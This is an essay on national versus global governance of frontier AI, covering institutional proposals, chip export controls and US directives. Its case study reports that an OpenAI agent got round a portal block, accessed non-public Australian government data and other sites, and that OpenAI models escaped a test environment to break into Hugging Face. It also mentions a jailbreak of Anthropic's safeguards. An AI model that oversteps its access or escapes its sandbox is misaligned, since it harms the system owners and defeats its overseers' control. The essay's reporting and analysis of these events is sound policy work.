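# Global or national governance of advanced AI, and the place of cultural diversity

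## National and global governance of AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Governments oversee it mainly through national governance, meaning one state's laws, agencies and courts. Global governance means rules or oversight that states worldwide agree on, whether or not a central body enforces them. People argue over national versus global governance because very few countries build frontier models, while people nearly everywhere use them or are affected by them.

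The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, shows roughly where notable AI models are made. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 50, those in China 30 and those in South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and a model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works there, so the figures show a general pattern rather than a complete count. Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

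Frontier AI also advances quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) observed that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. It cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A rule that covers only a handful of firms today may therefore soon cover hundreds.

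### What a host state controls

The host state is the country whose law governs the company that develops a frontier model. It can give that company orders, and its courts can enforce them. In June 2026, for instance, a US directive about foreign nationals' access led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

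Physical inputs give states a second kind of leverage. Training and running frontier models takes compute, or processing power, from specialised chips in large data centres. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of some chips and chip-making machines to China, so a country can hold part of this leverage without hosting a leading AI company. Staff matter too, and more AI researchers and developers live in the United States than anywhere else, though the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017.

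Other governments are trying to build their own capacity in pursuit of AI sovereignty, a term Stanford HAI uses to mean a state's ability to make independent decisions about AI within its jurisdiction. By 2025 China had 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41. Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa had 3, and South Asia had 2. Counting supercomputers somewhat overstates independence, since some governments build their "national" infrastructure in partnership with OpenAI or the chip designer Nvidia.

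### What "global governance" can mean

"Global governance of AI" can refer to arrangements that place very different demands on states. In the mildest, governments agree on common standards for what developers should test and disclose, and each government enforces them at home. A more demanding arrangement is international oversight of national regulators, in which an outside body checks whether each country has adopted the standards and applies them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for air safety. Oversight could go as far as inspecting data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. In the most far-reaching arrangement, states jointly own or control the models, the compute or the laboratory itself.

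Ho and colleagues sorted the proposals into four institutional models. A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to establish what is known about capabilities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Limited research and political pressure on the experts would make this difficult. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance, but it would need to keep up with the technology and persuade states to join. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems and share them with societies that the market serves badly, like the vaccine alliance Gavi, but it might spread dangerous capabilities. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and compute for safety research, like the physics laboratory CERN, but companies might refuse it access to their models,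 and it might draw safety researchers away from the firms that most need them. Ho and colleagues left open whether new or existing bodies should do these jobs.

### Arguments for a global level

Someone in one country can use an AI model from a second country to attack a third, whose government has no authority over the developer. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail even within the regulating state's own territory. *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, went further, arguing that governance can have no gaps because models spread so easily. Taken literally, that standard would make every partial agreement worthless, but Bremmer and Suleyman did not mean it literally, since they proposed at least three overlapping regimes.

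States also race each other. A government that slows its own companies for safety fears that a rival will not do the same. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than the technology, and so both see a pause as unilateral disarmament. Under an agreement that bound both, neither would fall behind the other by being cautious. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of the same dynamic, a race to the bottom on safety standards.

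If one country wins such a race, one government or a few companies could hold power that nobody else can check. Ho and colleagues suggested, as a speculative benefit of their Collaborative, that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make falling behind less dangerous.

The remaining argument concerns people who cannot elect the legislators who write the host state's AI law. Most countries lack the money and expertise to compete, and Bremmer and Suleyman expected these countries' access to frontier AI to depend on relations with a handful of corporations and states.

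In *The case for global governance of AI*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024) adds a moral argument to these practical ones. As AI grows more powerful, he argues, people acquire a responsibility to ensure that it benefits humanity as a whole and to deal with its risks. Because AI's effects cross borders, people can fully meet this responsibility only through global cooperation, and national regulation, however good, is not enough.

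Coeckelbergh then considers a harsher version that borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who held that life without a sovereign would be "nasty, brutish and short". On this view, states with no authority above them would compete without regard for safety or justice, and a global authority would have to rein them in. Coeckelbergh thinks the picture need not be so bleak, since the EU, the United States and China were already writing rules. But regulation in some places does not help people who live elsewhere, and he thinks that justice and equality require a global framework even without a race to the bottom. His case also does not depend on machines that match or exceed human intelligence. He worries that forecasts of such machines add to the power of executives like OpenAI's Sam Altman, who create the problem and also claim to sell the solution.

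In the Hobbesian version, the sovereign keeps the peace because nobody can resist it. An authority strong enough to overrule both the United States and China on AI might therefore become the unchecked power that people feared. Coeckelbergh replies that global governance need not mean world government, since it can also work through councils and international agreements, and that politics has always struggled to combine authority with legitimacy. This makes the proposal less frightening but also weaker, because a council that cannot compel the competitors leaves them free to keep competing.

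### Arguments against

Voters can dismiss a national government, but they have no comparable power over an international secretariat. Coeckelbergh thinks better design could narrow this gap, though he concedes that the UN's own advisory body on AI was not democratic enough because its membership was too selective.

International bodies are also slow. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that opened in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. AI also meets two conditions that, according to the paper, each make talks on new technologies go badly: a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, and companies know far more than governments do.

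Powerful states and companies may also capture the institution. A central body lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Dividing the work among many forums does not reliably prevent capture, since the richest states and companies can afford to send delegates to all of them.

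Some critics fear that global governance of AI would reduce local choice. Subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the most local level that can handle it, would leave much of AI policy to national or regional authorities, whose aims differ. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, describe an American approach to the internet that defers to markets, a European one that starts from rights and a Chinese one that starts from state control, and they expect the same split over AI. Coeckelbergh responds that human rights institutions have had partial success despite such differences, and that ethical frameworks for AI are surprisingly similar, citing UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. However, similar wording is weaker evidence of agreement than similar practice would be. Chinese rules restrict chatbot output about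 subverting state power, while the EU's AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and democracy, yet officials on both sides could describe their aim as preventing harm.

Another difficulty is compelling states to take part. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, and negotiators took the idea to the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich countries. Ho and colleagues considered incentives that might work on reluctant states. For example, countries could refuse AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions, much as they refuse flights from places without ICAO certification. That would hurt a company that needs foreign customers but have much less effect on a government that wants the model for its own armed forces.

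### Who is the "we"?

Proposals for global governance often say that "we" must act. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) asks who "we" are. His essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a book of more than 600 pages by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 study of centralisation. Chesterman found the word "we" over 400 times in the book. He objects that showing why humanity needs global rules does not show why those who hold power over AI would create them.

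States and companies hold different kinds of power. States can close markets, restrict chips and impose costs on firms. Companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to use and when to release it. Neither side's position is secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and the next administration declined to enforce them. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to bringing their digital laws into line with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

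Even among governments, only a small group is fully involved in international AI governance. Chesterman, who worked as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, repeats its 2024 finding that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries were party to none. He doubts that argument alone will change this, because major institutions have tended to follow catastrophe, as the League of Nations did after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second.

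His own short list of what is missing at the global level consists mainly of red lines against AI that humans could not control or contain, and enough transparency to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. He would apply existing human rights norms and product liability law to bias and ordinary safety. Someone who accepts that division could want a global authority for very few questions and national control of the rest.

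### One central body or many

In spring 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and Guterres supported the idea. Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year later, because the problems were too varied, there were too many actors, and relations between the major powers were too poor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another doubt found in the literature, which is that governments agree far less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

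Many scholars now expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same matter with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of plant genetic resources. Climate policy, for example, has a UN framework convention, the IPCC for science, separate funds, development banks and coalitions of cities. Klein and Patrick see three advantages for AI. Different bodies can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Membership can vary with the subject, so a dispute in one forum need not stop work in another. Governments can also start with non-binding commitments where a treaty would take years or never be agreed.

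The same loose arrangement lets governments duplicate work, leave gaps and choose whichever forum suits them. A dissatisfied state can even found a rival institution, which political scientists call competitive regime creation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) uses this idea to interpret WAICO, the new body led by China.

Cihon and colleagues weighed these trade-offs before the current wave of proposals. They defined centralisation as placing an issue under the authority of one umbrella body, and treated it as a matter of degree, with trade governance highly centralised and environmental governance much less so. Centralisation can give a body power over other areas of policy. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Without centralisation, treaties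 can undermine each other. The Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy. A single forum also costs less to attend, which matters most to poor states and civil society groups.

However, global governance involves a trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules drive states away, and rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left anyway. Forum shopping can help powerful states override weaker ones, as when rich countries moved intellectual property rules from one body to another until they reached the WTO, over the protests of developing states.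 It can also get around a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines won their ban by leaving a stalled forum for a new one.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on how a central body is designed. A capable one with a manageable mandate could do good, but a bad one, once locked in, might be worse than fragmentation because it would block later attempts. They also acknowledged that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states, which institutional design cannot remove. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill the gaps between them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* cites a first systematic mapping, from 2025, of more than a hundred such institutions. The mapping found that they had no hierarchy, were clustered in Europe and differed only weakly in function,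 which falls well short of the division of labour that Klein and Patrick had hoped for.

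## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal and the problem of cross-border harm

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website and retrieved files that were not public. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI is mainly subject to United States law, while the website belonged to Australia. The damage was small and the record is unusually detailed, so the case is a good test of the claim that national law cannot deal with harm that crosses borders.

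### From June to November 2026

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending. The portal lets researchers look up aggregate data on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. When the portal denied the agent certain information, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not released the model and was still evaluating it.

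Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest chronology, drawing on government emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. Nobody noticed the intrusion for 54 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs, but the company took another 29 days to tell Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, picked up the message the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

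A legal duty to report could have shortened only the 29 days, not the 54 days when neither side knew or the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

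Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor and said that the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". His account was too reassuring, because the documents tabled in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

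Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his testimony that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He also said that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time and had just alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

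On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. Several of the recommendations commit the government to less than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes recommendations that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting and that departments explore changes to criminal law. Albanese went further and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so for now Australia depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

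### What Australia could and could not compel

The government could shut the portal, search its logs and question its own officials, but for the most part it could only ask OpenAI to cooperate.

A Senate committee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, to a hearing on 1 October. Both declined, citing the short notice, and the committee could not summon executives who were outside Australia, as the Russian-language report *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026) noted. Kwon's appearance before a different committee five days later was voluntary, as was the original email. Both companies acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The timing of publicity was also negotiable, and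 the security chief of Services Australia planned to "seek agreement" that OpenAI would not announce the breach on its own.

Criminal law gave Australia more power in principle. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that the country's Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data and could apply to a breach with an Australian link. But an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot hold intent, the lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, even where the agent did something its operator had not foreseen. One of the accepted recommendations suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, under which the prosecutor would instead have to show that a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and that the company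 had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

No court has ruled on whether the agent broke existing law. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which also says that the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges. What looks like a lack of jurisdiction was therefore partly a decision not to use it, made by a government that also wanted American AI companies to invest in the country.

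The United States, as the host state, has a law that might apply. The US law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), writing in August about earlier incidents, argued that developers could be liable under the American computer fraud statute when their agents break into systems. In a June 2026 order, the president told the Attorney General to prioritise such cases. But American prosecutors decide whether to bring them, and Australia can only ask them to do so.

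In July, a month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a US company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped the test environment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face said that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Because the developer and the victim were both American, one country's police, courts and legislature could deal with the whole case. The break-in also prompted the review in which OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI might not have looked if its models had attacked only foreign organisations that failed to notice.

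### Why a host state may not prevent foreign harm

The argument from cross-border harm applies even to a careful host state with no hostile intent. If its government counts only the costs and benefits to its own people, it will reject some safeguards that are well worth having for the world. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents worldwide harm of 100, 5% of which would fall on the host state. The host would spend 10 to save itself 5, so it would not require the safeguard, even though the world would avoid 100 in harm for the same 10. If the harm were 1,000 instead, the host's share would be 50, well above the cost, and it would require the safeguard without any treaty.

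The host acts alone when its share of the harm is greater than the cost of the safeguard, which with these figures happens once worldwide harm passes 200. The world gains from the safeguard once the harm passes 10. Harms between 10 and 200 are worth preventing, but the host has no selfish reason to prevent them. The Medicare breach is the sort of event that falls in this range, since it was a nuisance to Australia and did almost no harm to the United States.

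On the arithmetic alone, the case for a global body is stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophes, because a disaster large enough to hurt everyone also hurts the host country enough to make it act. This is awkward for advocates of such a body, who usually stress catastrophes.

However, this arithmetic assumes that the host is certain of the harm. If it thinks a catastrophe of 1,000 has a one in ten chance, it will count the harm as 100 and its own share as 5, and it will decline again. If the safeguard would let a rival state overtake the host, the host may also put the safeguard's cost at 60 instead of 10, and then even a certain saving of 50 is not enough. And a host can restrain only its own developers. No country has a monopoly on AI development, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA points out in its textbook chapter *International Governance*, so strict American rules would not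 remove the risk from models built elsewhere. Catastrophes can therefore justify global rules too, but more because of uncertainty and rivalry than because the harm falls on foreigners.

The assumed 5% is also open to doubt. A safeguard that keeps agents inside their test environment protects American websites as well as Australian ones, and American companies such as Hugging Face are among the victims. With a cost of 10 and a harm of 100, the host breaks even when it bears 10% of the harm. The United States may well bear more than that, in which case it has reason to require the safeguard, and Australia benefits without contributing. The 5% is more realistic, and perhaps too high, for duties that help only foreigners, such as promptly notifying a foreign government, which OpenAI failed to do.

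Companies also have their own reasons to take care. No law obliged OpenAI to send Kwon to Sydney or to review its old runs, and it said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review. It wanted to repair its reputation in a country where AI companies hope to build data centres. This kind of pressure works after a scandal, and it works better for countries that have something AI companies want.

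The rest of the world could in principle pay the host to act. In the first example, other countries stand to gain 95, so they could cover the cost of 10 and still be 85 better off. But they would have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave cross-border risk as a reason for joining the Call for Control, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. Norway and Finland launched the call, an appeal for international oversight of frontier AI, in September.

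### Regulation by the countries where AI is used

The main alternative to a global body is for foreign governments to set conditions on access to their own markets if the host state will not protect foreigners. This requires no treaty and no consent from Washington or Beijing.

The EU has gone furthest with its AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide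 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

European rules can also protect people outside Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. CeSIA distinguishes a de facto version, in which a company applies EU standards everywhere because that is cheaper than running separate products for separate markets, from a de jure version, in which other governments copy the EU's law. Australia may partly copy it, since the duties it is considering include incident reports, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks.

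Suppose that in the numerical example 20% of the harm of 100 falls on the EU. If the EU demands the safeguard, it saves itself 20, while the cost of 10 falls mostly on a foreign company. The EU therefore has a strong reason to demand it, and if the company then protects everyone in the same way, the world avoids the full harm of 100. But a regulator that does not bear the cost may ask for too much. The EU would gain from a rule that saved Europeans 20 and cost an American developer 50, although the world would lose overall. European customers would bear some of that cost through higher prices and delayed products, but probably not all of it.

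The Medicare case reveals a different gap, because OpenAI had not put the model on any market and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that an agent accessing live government websites meets that description, though this is uncertain. The duty to report might not have applied either, because the Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights, and unauthorised access to aggregate health statistics may not qualify.

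The de facto effect is also weaker here, because it depends on a company finding it cheaper to sell one product than two, and an internal test doesn't involve selling anything. A government can get round this by setting conditions on the company's behaviour instead of on the model it sells. Australia is considering a duty of this kind, which would require companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. To enforce it, Australia would have to find out what happens during a training run in another country, which would again require the cooperation of the company or the host state.

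### Whether a small state can set conditions

At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked about a scenario in which an AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She agreed that the company behind the agent should have to pay, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this power to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

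Barbados might get the cut-off power, because a seller gives up little by agreeing to a clause that lets a customer stop using its service. This would be a small version of the power behind June's US directive to Anthropic. But it would not protect the bank. The agent that entered the Medicare portal did not come through any service that OpenAI sold to Australia. Even if Barbados cut off its users, an agent in an American data centre could still reach a Barbadian server.

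Liability deals with the harm more directly. A company that had to pay for the full 100, wherever the harm fell, would spend 10 on the safeguard without waiting for a regulator. But it pays only for breaches that somebody discovers. If victims notice one breach in twenty, the company can expect to pay 5 and will skip the safeguard. Liability therefore needs a duty to report breaches and penalties large enough to deter the company. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that any fine can be large enough to deter companies this rich and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Barbados would also have to collect the money, which is hard if the company has no assets there and American courts will not enforce the judgment.

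A developer faced with unlimited liability might leave Barbados, and Barbadians would then lose access to a technology that their competitors use. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, and one successful attack on a bank could cost a developer more than it would earn in Barbados over many years. Australia has more to bargain with, including about 28 million people and land for data centres, but it is also cautious. Its cybersecurity agencies want frontier companies to train models in the country so that the government can gain "access and influence". Larger countries than Barbados also risk annoying the host state, and Washington has already criticised Australia for banning children under 16 from social media.

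French President Emmanuel Macron's proposal would give small states more bargaining power. In a video message to the same summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 and the market in Barbados is worth 1 to it. The company would leave Barbados rather than comply, but it would comply if twenty such countries made the same demand together, because their markets would be worth 20. If the group also included one or two large economies, most developers could not afford to leave.

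Companies can easily agree to principles, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia that they would welcome mandatory reporting. For the condition to change what companies do, the participating states would need to agree on what the principles mean, appoint someone to check that companies follow them, and be willing to shut out a popular product when its maker does not. These arrangements would provide much of what supporters of a global body are asking for, but the states could start without the United States and China.

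## United States control of the leading AI companies

Australia could do little more than ask OpenAI to cooperate, but the US government can give orders to American developers. It also decides who may buy the chips that most frontier AI runs on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining tenth.

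### Controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American technology goes into designing and making them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and most countries fell in between and faced caps. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it held back American innovation. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 (A&O Shearman,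 *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

The regulation that repealed it, released on 16 November, has no country tiers but restricts a practice the older rules allowed, in which Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule can also apply to chips already in place, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)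 points out, so a data centre in Malaysia may need American permission to take on a new client years after it bought its equipment.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American company in Singapore therefore has easier access to chips than a Singaporean one. Singapore had joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration on secure technology supply chains the day before BIS released the rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

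Some chips still get through. Gomes describes a network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions, and claimed that it rivalled leading American systems. Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users towards smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored software. This probably happens to some extent, but we can't conclude from smuggling alone that the controls have failed, because we would need to know how much more AI China would have built if it could have bought chips openly.

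### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Chip controls take years to affect what people can do with AI. In June 2026 the US government managed it in one evening.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because of its hacking ability, but had extra safeguards that blocked or redirected sensitive requests. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate American from foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known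 American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found one, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had responded recklessly and lost the government's trust. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because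 the letter gave no details of the security concern and neither side has described the technical changes that ended the dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send a company a private letter of this kind without their approval.

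The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt releases anything. Fable's users see its replies but not its weights, architecture or code, and BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to the source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

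Three days later the Commerce Department let selected American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after negotiations rather than a court ruling. In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

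### Government influence over new releases

Another developer, OpenAI, at first limited its new GPT-5.6 model in late June to partners the administration had approved. The company said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Developers are officially free to decide whether to give the government early access to their models. An executive order from June 2026 tells federal agencies to set up a framework through which developers can share a model up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. A company that expects such a letter if it refuses has little choice. Gregory Meeks, the senior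 Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

The government can also pressure a company as a customer. In March, after contract talks with Anthropic failed, the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. One federal judge paused the label, but an appeals court refused to do so in a separate case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

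On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The outside auditors could still discover a good deal, but a foreign government would presumably have to ask the company or the White House for their findings.

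*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) offers an explanation for this mixture of pressure and leniency. It argues that governments tend to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because successful companies add to national power. The Fable directive is partly a counterexample, since it left a leading American company without its best public model for 18 days. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had approved Fable, he said the aim was to strengthen American leadership in AI, which fits the theory well.

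### The American position on global governance

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that a good future with AI depended on free citizens and sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. He also criticised what he saw as a fixation on social equity and existential risk.

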